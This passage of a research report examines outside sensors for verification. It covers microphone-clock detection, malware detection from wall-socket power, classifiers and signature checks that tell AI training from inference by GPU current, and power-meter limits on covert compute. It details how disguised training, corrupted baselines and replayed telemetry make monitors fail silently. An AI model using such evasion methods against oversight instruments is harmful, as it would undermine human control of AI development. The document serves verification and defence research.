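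The clock frequency and the best place for the probe differ between models. To find them, the user scans the case once with the microphone on and once with it off. TickTock then looks for a clock frequency that appears only in the first scan. It also looks for multiples of each frequency, because the basic frequency was missing from more than 60 percent of the successful detections. A third scan finds the spot where the signal is clearest.

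Ramesh and colleagues tried this on 30 laptops and found the microphone's clock on 27. The three failures were all MacBooks, probably because of their aluminium cases and short cables. The researchers tested ten more MacBooks with better equipment and still could not detect the signal consistently. On the 27 successful laptops, they collected 650 readings in each state over three minutes, then tested other conditions:

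| Condition | Devices | Correct with microphone on | Correct with microphone off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording program running, or not | 27 laptops | 99.6% | 100% |
| Speakers in use | 27 laptops | Not given | 26.2% |
| Speakers in use, released 2019 or later | 6 laptops | Not given | 83.4% |
| Older audio driver (Ubuntu 16.04) | 2 laptops | Over 99% | Near 0% |
| Phones, tablets, smart speakers and webcams | 21 of 40 tested | 86.2% | 100% |

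The speakers caused false alarms on 20 of the 27 laptops because those laptops use the same clock for the speakers and the microphone. The average of 26.2 percent is close to 7 out of 27, so the clock evidently came on almost every time on the affected laptops and almost never on the rest. With the older driver, two laptops supplied the clock all the time, and so did four of the eight smart speakers tested.

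Suppose a laptop's log records the microphone as off for an hour. On a laptop that TickTock handles well, a steady absence of the microphone's clock signal would confirm the entry. If the signal appeared while the speakers were silent, it would contradict the entry. If it appeared while music was playing on one of the affected laptops, the probe couldn't show whether the entry was true. The probe also can't show what happened to the sound, because the laptop may have immediately discarded the data the microphone produced.

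Speed and interference also limit detection. TickTock detected an active microphone 97.5 percent of the time when each check took an average of 0.26 seconds, but only 0.27 percent at 0.15 seconds, because the receiver was too slow. An RFID reader, such as those used for access cards, masked the signal in a magnetic probe 1 centimetre away. At 9 centimetres the reader had almost no effect, and a probe that sensed the electric field worked even at 1 centimetre.

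### Detecting malware from the wall socket

TickTock looks for one known signal. Detecting that a machine is running something it shouldn't is harder when you don't know in advance what that will be. In *WattsUpDoc*, Clark, Ransford and colleagues tried to do this for medical devices, whose manufacturers often forbid hospitals to install antivirus software.

Researchers tested a machine that mixes liquids for intravenous feeding, called a compounder, and an industrial computer that controls equipment in an electrical substation. Both ran an embedded version of Windows XP. The researchers used a resistor in the wall outlet to record each device's current 250,000 times a second. They divided the recordings into five-second samples and described each with 18 numbers, including its average, its variation and the energy in ten frequency bands. They then trained three machine-learning programs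 to distinguish normal samples from samples recorded while malware was running.

For malware in the training data, the accuracy was about 94 percent on the compounder and 99.5 percent on the substation computer. The more realistic test used malware that the programs had not seen before. It gave these results, where precision is the share of alarms that were correct and recall is the share of infected samples that raised an alarm:

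| Device | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounder | 88.5% | 93.5% | 92.1% |
| Substation computer | 84.9% | 98.3% | 80.8% |

Clark and colleagues take the high precision to mean that there were few false alarms. But precision depends on how many of the samples are infected, and here most of them were. If s is the infected share, r the recall and q the precision, then

accuracy = 1 − s × [(1 − r) + r × (1 − q) / q]

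Solving for s gives about 80 percent for the compounder and 73 percent for the substation computer. False alarms then come to roughly 26 percent of normal samples for the compounder and 4 percent for the substation computer. These figures are approximate because the published ones are averages over ten runs. In the test with known malware, the compounder's listed recall of 73 to 78 percent fits the sample counts only if it refers to normal samples, which would again mean that about a quarter of them raised an alarm.

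A working hospital device is nearly always clean. With 17,280 five-second samples in a day, a clean compounder would raise about 4,500 false alarms a day at those rates, and a clean substation computer about 660. The real figures could be lower, since a device in use spends its time differently from one in a test. An operator could also wait for many alarms in a row before acting, but this helps less if false alarms cluster around one activity, such as running the compounder's pump. Clark and colleagues suggest using the system to gather evidence for later investigation, which seems sensible given these rates.

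The researchers also could not install antivirus software to confirm an infection, so they counted one as successful if the malware started without a visible error. Some of the samples labelled as infected may therefore have contained very little malicious activity. Two US hospitals were trialling the system in April 2015, according to WeLiveSecurity (2015), a security company's news site, but the report gives no results.

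### Recording what is normal

Most of these methods compare a machine with its own past behaviour, so they need a record from before anyone compromised it, which can be hard to guarantee. Clark and colleagues assume that devices leave the factory clean, but they bought their compounder at auction, and its software contained signs that it had been connected to a Windows network. If malware was already present, the programs would have learned to treat it as normal.

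Fawaz and colleagues likewise assume that the machine is clean when the box first learns the machine's current levels. Before the box relearns them, their procedure is to wipe the machine's storage and install a clean operating system. That may be enough for an owner, but a verifier could not assume a clean start and would have to watch the operator wipe every machine, because current levels differ even between processors of the same model. With TickTock, a verifier can instead find the clock frequency and leakage point on a separate laptop bought from a shop, because these are common to the laptop model. If malware kept the microphone on during both scans, the clock would appear in both, and TickTock would report that it could not find a suitable signal rather than learn a false baseline.

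Normal behaviour also changes. An audio driver update took TickTock from useless to nearly perfect on two laptops, and an update could also have the opposite effect. Clark and colleagues expect WattsUpDoc to raise false alarms on ordinary PCs, because people use them for too many different things and install new programs. AI servers also run a changing mix of jobs, so they may have the same problem. After each change, someone has to decide whether to record a new baseline. An operator who makes that decision alone can get the verifier's instrument to accept almost anything as normal.

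The instrument also needs protection, and keeping it separate from the machine under test helps. PowerAlert accepts only the result of its own checking program from the machine, and Huang and Snowden's monitor runs its own code on its own processor. The verifier can also hash-chain the instrument's readings and attest to its software. Hash-chaining and attestation are more useful here than on the machine under test, because the verifier chose the sensor and has reason to believe the readings were true when recorded.

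If someone moves the probe or it comes loose from a quiet machine, it gives much the same reading as one that is working properly, so the verifier has to test it with an event that should register. Users of Huang and Snowden's phone monitor can do this by briefly turning off airplane mode in a safe place. If the monitor then shows no traffic for a radio, the monitor is faulty.

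## Can an outside sensor tell what kind of work an AI chip is doing?

Suppose a company reports that a group of its AI chips has run only inference, but an outsider suspects the chips were training a model, which means changing its parameters (the numbers that determine what it does). The difference could matter because some proposed international agreements would restrict large training runs but permit inference. The computation that an operator says its hardware is running is called declared work. A sensor on a chip's power supply can test whether the declared work was inference if training draws current in a recognisably different way.

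Average power is a poor guide, because both kinds of work consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100 GPU. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. Changes in the current over time are more informative.

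### One training step

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step has three phases:

1. In the forward pass, the GPU feeds a batch of examples through the model's layers to get its predictions. The arithmetic units are busy, so the GPU draws a high and fairly steady current.
2. In the backward pass, the GPU works back through the layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to the errors in those predictions. This phase lasts longer, and the current varies more.
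3. In the parameter update, the GPU adjusts the parameters slightly. It does little arithmetic on each one but has to fetch it from memory and write it back. The arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting, so the current drops.

The backward pass takes longer because it needs about twice as much arithmetic. For a typical layer with input X and parameters W, the forward pass needs one multiplication, Y = XW. If G describes how the error changes with Y, the backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size:

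G × Wᵀ and Xᵀ × G

The first result goes back to the previous layer, and the second says how to adjust W. (The small T means that the table's rows and columns swap places.)

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power used in 1,788 fine-tuning runs, in which a GPU trains a finished model further. The forward pass appeared as a short stretch of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more variable one. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) describes the same contrast. Power also fell sharply at regular intervals, when the software paused to save a copy of the model. The GPUs' own sensors took readings ten times a second, so the data can't show anything much shorter than a tenth of a second.

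An outside probe can be much faster. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cables of an H200, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA. They found that training differs most from inference in its parameter update, a quiet phase that inference lacks.

This coil can't detect the rhythm of the training steps directly, because it responds only to changes faster than 34 a second, and a full training cycle took just over a second for the three models with listed times. The rhythm can still be recovered by measuring the strength of the fast ripple in the current over each 2-millisecond interval, because the ripple weakens during the update and recovers afterwards.

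### How inference differs

A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once in a forward pass, and the GPU draws high power for a short time. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The GPU must read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so decode lasts longer and draws less power. Wang and colleagues observed that a server handling a continuous stream of requests swings between these two levels, without the deep, regular drops of a training run that saves copies of the model.

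Prefill is harder than decode to tell apart from training, because in the H100 tests its ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic could be almost exactly the same as training's. Inference traces also depend heavily on the timing of customers' requests. When requests came rarely or in bursts, the gap between low and high power widened from about 20 watts to 1,100 watts. A verifier who has seen a server only under heavy traffic may therefore not recognise its trace when traffic is light.

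Rahman and Tajdari point to a difference between training and inference that an operator can't remove by disguising the work. Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same text, and so about three times as much energy. But inference on three times as much text would use about the same energy as the training, and a power sensor doesn't measure the amount of text. The ratio is therefore useful only if the verifier also knows how much text the chips processed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses the separate question of how much computation a power reading implies.

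### Two ways to use the trace

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two approaches. In the first, the verifier runs examples of permitted and prohibited work on its own chips and records the sensor readings. It uses these recordings to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, and applies it to readings from the operator's chips. The classifier may fail if the operator uses different chips, models or software, or disguises training in a way the verifier didn't foresee.

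In the second approach, inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips are running permitted work, and record the current while it runs. After they leave, a program flags any current that does not resemble those recordings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) calls this a signature check. It needs no examples of training. It should also be harder to evade, because hidden training would have to resemble a particular permitted program, not just look different from training.

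The inspectors would see valuable code, which an operator may not accept. Scher and Thiergart expect the content of the data to barely affect the trace, so a model answering questions about sport should look much like the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. If they are right, the operator could let the inspectors watch harmless questions and keep the sensitive ones private, but the sensor also couldn't reveal what anyone is using the model for.

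A hybrid approach avoids some of the access problem. According to Kimpson, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes recording the signatures of permitted work on the verifier's own hardware. Those signatures then have to also apply to the operator's chips, which is one of the difficulties with the classifier.

Three studies from 2026 test these approaches:

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
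|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Classifier | Classifier | Signature check |
| Sensor | The GPU's own telemetry | External current probe | External current probe |
| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million | About 200,000 |
| Hardware | Nine GPU types | One H200 | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second traces | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy on unseen models | All 188 scored episodes of hidden training detected |

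The results in the last row are not comparable, because each study used different work, different time windows and a different definition of success.

### Recognising training with a classifier

Rahman and Tajdari took nine kinds of reading from each GPU, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Of their runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation or cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was a random forest, which takes the most common answer from many decision trees. It classified 30 seconds of readings at a time, with 98.2 percent accuracy on runs that were not used to build it. Always answering "training" would have been right for about 62 percent of the runs.

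The classifier wrongly reported training in 3.06 percent of the windows that contained none. A GPU that runs only inference produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows a day, so at that rate it would cause about 88 false alarms a day. Waiting for several alarms in a row would not help if the classifier mistook one company's main product for training, because the false alarms would probably continue all day.

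When the classifier was trained on eight GPU types and tested on undisguised work on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate. The ninth GPU had probably run many of the same programs as the others, so this is stronger evidence that the classifier works on new chips than that it works on new programs. Variety in the training data was important, since classifiers trained on a single consumer graphics card were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre GPUs.

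Gargiulo and Kulp tested more directly whether a classifier works on models it wasn't trained on. For each of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, they made ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training. They also made ten recordings of each of 25 other conditions, including an idle GPU. They trained a classifier, also a random forest, on some of the models and tested it on the rest. It was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for always answering "training". The classifier used only the signal's shape and frequencies, not its size.

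Almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second. Reducing the sampling rate from 9.8 million to 38,000 readings a second lowered accuracy only from 97 to 95 percent, so a verifier might be able to use much cheaper equipment.

The conditions favoured the classifier in two ways. First, Gargiulo and Kulp chose settings that ensured every training trace contained at least one complete parameter update. Each step may take longer for a large model. Scher and Thiergart calculate 6.2 seconds for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so a five-second recording of that run might contain no update, and a verifier would need longer recordings. Second, the inference examples included only prefill, not decode. Prefill is the harder case, but a classifier for a real service would have to learn both.

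Kimpson tested the two published versions of this classifier on recordings from another H200 set-up. The version that learned only from ordinary work wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of the prefill windows as training and missed one of three hidden training runs entirely. The version that also learned from disguised training caught all three runs but flagged every prefill window as training. The two set-ups sampled and filtered the current differently, which may explain some of these errors. A verifier would face the same kind of mismatch, with no warning of which mistake to expect from either version.

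### Telemetry or an outside probe?

The 98.2 percent figure assumes that nobody has tampered with the telemetry, for example by replaying readings from an earlier session of inference. Rahman and Tajdari say that a real system would therefore need three protections:

- The monitor must read the GPU's counters through a path that the operator's software can't alter.
- The hardware must sign the readings and show that they are new, to prevent replay.
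- Attestation must show that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

The study tested the classifier, not these protections. It shows how much can be learned from telemetry that hasn't been falsified. This is useful to a cloud company monitoring its customers, because they don't control the machine's underlying software. An outside verifier checking the cloud company can't count on the same safeguard, because the company does control that software.

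The study also includes a small outside check, in which the researchers compared the power readings of an RTX 5080 graphics card in a desktop with those of a smart plug for 13,571 seconds. In undisguised work, each extra watt in the GPU's readings corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall. In some disguised runs, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts instead of the usual 68 to 80. Only the plug measured this increase, because the GPU's readings, though accurate, didn't cover the rest of the computer.

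With an external probe, an operator who wants to hide training can't change the readings and has to change the computation itself. But the verifier needs physical access to the hardware, protection for the probe, and probably someone on site, as Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge. The probe also has to cover every power input. Kimpson's probe measured the GPU's auxiliary cable but missed the current that enters through the motherboard slot.

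### Training in disguise

All three studies tested training disguised as something else, and detection was less reliable for some of the disguises. The two classifiers' performance depended most on whether their training data had included the disguise.

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then improved the classifier, producing 20 families of disguise in total. The classifier detected every family once it had trained on examples of that family. When they left one family at a time out of the training, detection averaged 92.2 percent and was below 90 percent for five of the 20 families. In the last round, the evader could examine an earlier version of the classifier, and detection of unfamiliar disguises ranged from 43 to 87 percent.

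Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the traces for three disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a test for individual parameter updates raised the fourth figure to at least 98 percent. For the models with reported slowdowns, the disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so the operator would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time. That could ruin a commercial project, but Scher and Thiergart consider a government that would accept substantial expense to break an agreement.

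Long training runs give the detector many chances. If it catches 48 percent of five-second traces and each result is independent, the chance of missing ten in a row is about 1 in 700. But the results may not be independent, because if a disguise works well for one particular model, the detector may miss that model every time.

Kimpson's signature check flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows for each of five disguises, without being trained on any of them. The test did not include the disguise on which the two classifiers did worst, so these results are not directly comparable with the classifiers' much weaker worst results. They also come from recordings that Kimpson used while developing the method.

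### A check that learns only the declared work

The signature check uses an isolation forest, a set of trees that repeatedly split the recordings at random until each one is alone. An unusual recording tends to be alone after only a few splits, so the number of splits measures how unusual it is. Kimpson's forest was trained on recordings of prefill, decode and idle time, all using one small language model with 168 million parameters.

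A second set of recordings, of decode and idle time, fixed the threshold. Kimpson set it at the score that 5 percent of this second set exceeded. The monitor then worked through a full day of recordings:

1. Every second, it took the latest five seconds of current and gave them a score.
2. It flagged the window if the score was above the threshold.
3. It started an alarm when three of the last five windows had flags.
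4. It ended the alarm after five windows in a row without one.

The recordings included 192 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from 5.1 seconds to 4 minutes. Recording breaks cut four of them short. For each of the other 188, the monitor was in alarm during the episode or within five seconds of its end, but 47 of these episodes began while an earlier alarm was still on. The median delay of 3.0 seconds covers only the episodes that started a new alarm. The delay can be shorter than the five-second window because a window that is only partly training can already look unusual.

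During declared work with no hidden training, the monitor raised no false alarms in 0.475 hours of decode and one in 8.35 hours of idle time. The decode period is too short to rule out frequent false alarms. If false alarms occur at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in 0.475 hours is exp(−0.475r), which falls to 5 percent when r is 6.3. The result is therefore compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day for each GPU. To reduce this limit to one a day, a verifier would need about three days of declared inference without an alarm.

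For comparison, Kimpson built a classifier from labelled recordings made on the same GPU. It also detected all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms on the decode recordings where the signature check raised none. Those recordings cover too little time to show that the signature check is better. The signature check's clearer advantage is that the verifier does not have to supply examples of training.

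### Loud and silent failure

The signature check depends on good baseline recordings of the operator's own chips. An inspector may forget to record one kind of declared work, or the operator may secretly train while the inspector is recording. Kimpson tested both problems and divided the results into loud and silent failures. Loud failures raise alarms on declared work, so the verifier knows something is wrong, while silent failures miss hidden training and raise no such alarms.

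The same omission can cause either kind. It depends on which set of recordings is incomplete:

| Recordings to learn from | Recordings to set the threshold | Hidden episodes | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill and idle | Decode and idle | None missed | One false alarm, on idle | None |
| Decode only | Decode only | An alarm was already on at the start of 164 | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
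| Decode only | Decode and idle | All 188 missed | No alarms | Silent |

In the second row, the monitor has never been shown an idle GPU, so it flags idle time as suspicious. This makes the monitor useless, but the failure is obvious. In the third row, idle time is still unfamiliar and still gets high scores, but those scores now help set the threshold, raising it from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training falls below this new threshold, so the monitor doesn't flag it. A verifier who saw only the alarms couldn't distinguish this monitor from a working one.

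A small amount of training in the threshold recordings has a similar effect. Adding 18 windows of training, or a minute and a half of recording, to Kimpson's threshold set of 340 windows reduced detection of the hidden run most similar to declared work from 100 percent to zero. The threshold is set so that 5 percent of the windows score above it, which is about 18 of the new total of 358. The training windows made up nearly all of that 5 percent, so the threshold rose to the level of their scores.

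A different silent failure occurs when the recordings that the monitor learns from include training, because the monitor then learns to classify training as normal. When training made up 7 percent of those recordings, the monitor no longer flagged any part of a separate run that fine-tuned the whole model. Detection of the hidden run fell to zero only when training made up 60 percent of the recordings, even though that run was easy to miss in the previous test.

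Someone the verifier trusts therefore has to be present for the recordings and confirm what the chips are running. A single visit isn't enough. A baseline from about four minutes of decode on one day wrongly flagged 11 percent of the rest of the run it came from and 29 percent of decode on other days. The full baseline, which covered several days, flagged only 0.6 percent of the decode in the test.

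### What a positive control reveals

A positive control tests a detector on something it should find, like the airplane-mode test for the phone monitor in the previous section. Here the verifier runs a known training job on the GPU and checks that the monitor flags it.

This control easily exposes the silent failure in the table, because the working monitor flagged every window of ordinary, undisguised training and the silent one flagged 0.17 percent. The control does not expose the corrupted threshold. With those 18 windows added, the monitor missed the hidden run completely but still flagged more than 99.6 percent of ordinary training. Ordinary training looks so unlike the declared work that its scores stayed above even the raised threshold.

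A successful control therefore shows only that the monitor can detect training at least as conspicuous as the control. Kimpson recommends controls that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work the verifier fears would. To make them, the verifier needs realistic examples of disguised training. With the signature check, the verifier can build the monitor without such examples but still needs them to test it.

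### What an alarm means

An alarm from a signature check means the chip is running undeclared work, which may or may not be training. When Kimpson's GPU ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Those alarms were correct, but a verifier who read them as evidence of training would have been wrong every time. The scores don't distinguish the types of work either, because hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

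An alarm doesn't show that a model changed, either. Kimpson included runs that went through every phase of training but discarded each update, leaving the model unchanged. Their current looked like training, and the monitor flagged all of them.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. The operator may have installed new software or forgotten to declare a maintenance job. Inspectors would have to look at the code to find out, so the number of alarms with innocent causes largely determines how much access the operator has to grant.

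The declared work must also be specific. When Kimpson left prefill out of the baseline, the monitor flagged every prefill window, even though prefill is half of what a language model does with any request. An operator with dozens of models and a stream of updates would have to declare and record each new kind of work. Nobody has measured how quickly that burden grows, or whether a baseline that covers so many kinds of work would still exclude training. The margin was already narrow with one model, with declared work scoring as high as 0.68 and undeclared work as low as 0.66.

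### Beyond one GPU

The two studies with external probes each used a single H200. Companies train their largest models on clusters of thousands of GPUs, and no one has published a test of a signature check on such a cluster. Kimpson's model has 168 million parameters, about 1/2,400 as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Larger models have longer steps, and GPUs in a cluster spend part of each step exchanging data, so the traces may look quite different.

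More GPUs could make detection easier. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight GPUs in one machine and detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training across several GPUs, even with unfamiliar disguises. They attribute this to the heavy communication between GPUs during training, which an operator would also have to disguise. A probe that measures electric current would detect that communication only indirectly. A meter on a whole building would combine the power use of thousands of GPUs in one trace. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) has so far studied this problem with simulated power data.

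The largest gap in the evidence is how well detection works against an operator who adapts. Kimpson fixed the disguises in advance, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. A real operator could buy the same GPU and probe, build a similar detector, and adjust the training until the detector no longer caught it. Rahman and Tajdari came closest to testing this. They let the evader examine the classifier, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell as low as 43 percent. Nobody seems to have tried this on a signature check that uses outside signals, since Kimpson found no earlier study of such a check.

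## Can a power meter tell how much an AI chip computed?

Some rules on AI depend on how much computation a company uses. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication). A signature check can flag undeclared work on a chip, but it doesn't count operations. Measuring energy might work better. Every operation uses some energy, so the total a chip draws should set an upper limit on how many operations it performed.

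*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposed using power meters to check how much an AI chip computed. The verifier would multiply the metered power by the chip's energy efficiency and compare the result with the operations the operator declared. Baker, its lead author, later tested the idea with Kimpson and Graham in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They found that power readings alone put only a loose limit on how much a chip could have computed.

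### From power to operations

The analysis starts from a simple model of a chip's power:

P = r × F + P0

Here F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one uses, and P0 is the overhead, the power used for everything other than computing, such as leakage and cooling. Energy per operation is usually given in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A chip that performs a trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each uses one watt for computing.

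A verifier cannot calculate how many operations a chip performs per second from its power draw alone. Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 80 are overhead. The other 220 watts could power 110 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules each, or 220 trillion at 1 picojoule each. The power trace would be the same in both cases, so a more accurate meter would not help. The verifier also needs to know the energy per operation and the overhead power, and the operator's choices affect both.

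### What changes the energy of an operation

Transistors use energy when they switch. The energy per operation depends on how many transistors switch and on the square of the supply voltage. Clock speed doesn't directly affect it, because a faster clock raises the power and the number of operations per second in the same proportion.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on an A100 by multiplying two tables of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations, whatever numbers the tables contain. They tried every combination of five number formats, six patterns of data and two patterns of memory use.

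The number format mattered most. A 32-bit format stores each number more precisely than an 8-bit one, but needs more circuitry to multiply it. With the data and memory use held fixed, the format that used the most energy per operation typically used 13.5 times as much as the one that used the least. Newer chips add even smaller formats. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that a Blackwell GPU drew about 17 watts in a 4-bit format and 46 in an 8-bit one. Those figures depend on speed as well as energy per operation, so they can't be compared directly with the A100's. But they suggest that a verifier would have to measure the range of energy per operation again for each generation of chip.

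The values of the numbers alone made a 1.88-fold difference, because a table of zeros causes little transistor switching and random numbers cause a lot. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse found that changing only the data changed an A100's power by up to 38 percent. For a given number format, the running time stayed the same to within microseconds, so timing the work would not have revealed the difference. The trends were similar on a V100 and an H100.

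A chip can draw more power while computing less. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), the power for one type of multiplication ranged from roughly 60 to 100 percent of the GPU's design limit, depending on the data. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that the GPU in that experiment did 19.4 trillion operations a second with fixed values and 18.6 trillion with random ones. The run with random values drew 67 percent more power and did 4 percent less work per second.

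Memory use changed the energy per operation by only 4 percent in Kimpson's test, because a large multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. Other computations fetch more data per operation. In *Analyzing GPU Energy Consumption in Data Movement and Storage*, Delestrac, Miquel and colleagues (2024) estimated that an A100 needs at least 107 pJ to read 32 bytes from its nearest cache and 2,090 pJ to read them from main memory. When they trained an image-recognition model, moving data accounted for up to 84 percent of the energy used above the idle level.

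A language model's decode stage is an extreme case because it reads parameters repeatedly. For the H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses figures of 0.52 pJ per 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ per bit read from main memory, so fetching one 16-bit parameter takes about 187 pJ. The fetch adds 93 pJ to each operation if the chip uses the parameter for two operations, but only 0.19 pJ if it uses it for a thousand. Ranges measured on large multiplications may therefore be much too narrow for declared work that is mostly decode.

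The last factor is voltage, which a chip normally raises and lowers with its clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues could not measure its effect because the computing cluster didn't let them set the clock speed. They assumed the voltage can vary by about 10 percent either way, which can change the energy per operation by a factor of up to (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. A single correction for clock speed would not be enough, because graphs in NVIDIA's *Energy Efficiency GTC* (2024) show that an H100's power falls at different rates for different programs as the clock slows.

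Across all the combinations tested, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ, a factor of 25, before any allowance for voltage.

### The largest amount a meter reading can't rule out

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the most undeclared computation consistent with the meter's readings, as a share of the machine's capacity. Capacity is the number of operations the machine could perform in the period at its peak rate in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the readings can't rule out undeclared work of up to a tenth of capacity.

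The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that nobody has tampered with it. It also assumes that the declared work ran in the declared format, which a verifier would have to confirm separately.

One limit is energy. Let h be the share of capacity that the declared work uses. Each declared operation costs between r_low and r_high, and the overhead can vary by ΔP0 watts. A verifier who wants to avoid accusing an honest operator has to accept any total up to the most that the declared work could have used. If it in fact used the least, the difference is energy that undeclared work could have used without the total looking too high. Dividing that energy by u, the least that an undeclared operation can cost, gives a number of operations. Dividing again by the machine's capacity gives

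energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / u + ΔP0 / (u × F_max)

where F_max is the peak rate in the declared format. The length of the period cancels out, so metering the chip for longer doesn't lower this limit.

The other limit is spare capacity. The declared work occupies at least a share h of the machine's time, so undeclared work can have at most the remaining 1 − h. If the undeclared work uses a format that runs g times as fast as the declared one, then

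capacity limit = (1 − h) × g

β is the smaller of the two. More declared work raises the energy limit, because there is more uncertainty about what that work cost, but it also leaves less time for anything else.

### The A100 case

The main example has declared work in a 16-bit format and undeclared work in an 8-bit one, which is the cheapest format on the A100. These are the inputs:

| Quantity | Value | Source |
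|---|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | Measured with different data and memory use |
| Least energy per undeclared operation | 0.51 pJ | Measured with 8-bit zeros |
| Variation in overhead | 41.2 watts | Measured in five idle conditions |
| Peak 16-bit rate | 312 trillion operations a second | Published by NVIDIA |
| Capacity ratio, g | 2 | Published 8-bit peak divided by the 16-bit peak |

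The 0.51 pJ is the energy that each extra operation adds. Kimpson and colleagues varied the number of extra operations within a fixed ten seconds and measured how much the total energy rose as that number increased. They estimated 0.53 pJ per operation, and 0.51 is the lower end of the margin of error. Dividing the chip's total energy by its total operations would have included some idle power in the figure for each operation, although the chip would have drawn that power anyway.

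The overhead ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold card to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing 5 percent for error at each end widens the range to 59.8–101.0 watts, a spread of 41.2 watts.

The slope of the energy limit is (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about 2.14. For the intercept, 312 trillion operations a second at 0.51 pJ each would use 159 watts, and 41.2 / 159 is about 0.26. So the energy limit is 2.14h + 0.26 and the capacity limit is 2 × (1 − h):

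| Share of capacity in declared use | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The worst case is at 42 percent declared use, where the two limits meet. There, the meter can't rule out undeclared computation equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in the declared format. β can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

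A busy machine leaves less room for undeclared work, so a verifier might prefer operators to keep their chips fully used. But AI training commonly achieves only about half of a chip's theoretical peak, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. At 50 percent declared use, β is 1.0, close to the worst case. That may overstate the room for undeclared work, since a chip training at half its peak rate spends much of its unused capacity waiting for data, and undeclared work could not use all of that time.

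### Why the true figure lies between 0.41 and 1.16

The upper figure, 1.16, assumes the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive undeclared work. Nobody has shown that a chip can reach all three at once. The calculation also uses published peak rates, which the test programs did not achieve. With the rates that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the figure falls to 0.91. They keep the higher figure because an operator might have faster programs than theirs.

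The lower figure was measured on another A100, where declared work took up 21.6 percent of capacity and undeclared work amounted to 41 percent. The total energy stayed below the test's alarm level, which was the average for honest runs plus three standard deviations. The highest of the repeated runs was below that level by only 0.86 percent of the honest average. At that level of declared use, the formula gives a limit of 0.72, well above the measured 0.41. The worst case for a real A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, provided the measured ranges are right.

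Even the lower figure is too high for a meter to be much use on its own. If a verifier suspected undeclared work equal to a quarter of a machine's capacity, the energy total could still be consistent with the operator's declaration.

### How further checks lower the bound

The verifier can narrow the range of some inputs with other evidence or with assumptions about the undeclared work. In this table, each row keeps everything above it:

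| Added check or assumption | Effect on the inputs | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the declared number format | None; this is the case above | 1.16 |
| The verifier observes clock speed and memory use | Removes voltage and memory use as unknowns | No figure |
| The verifier runs the declared work again on its own chips | Uncertainty about declared energy falls from 1.09 to about 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
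| Undeclared work resembles two AI workloads that the researchers measured | Least energy per undeclared operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
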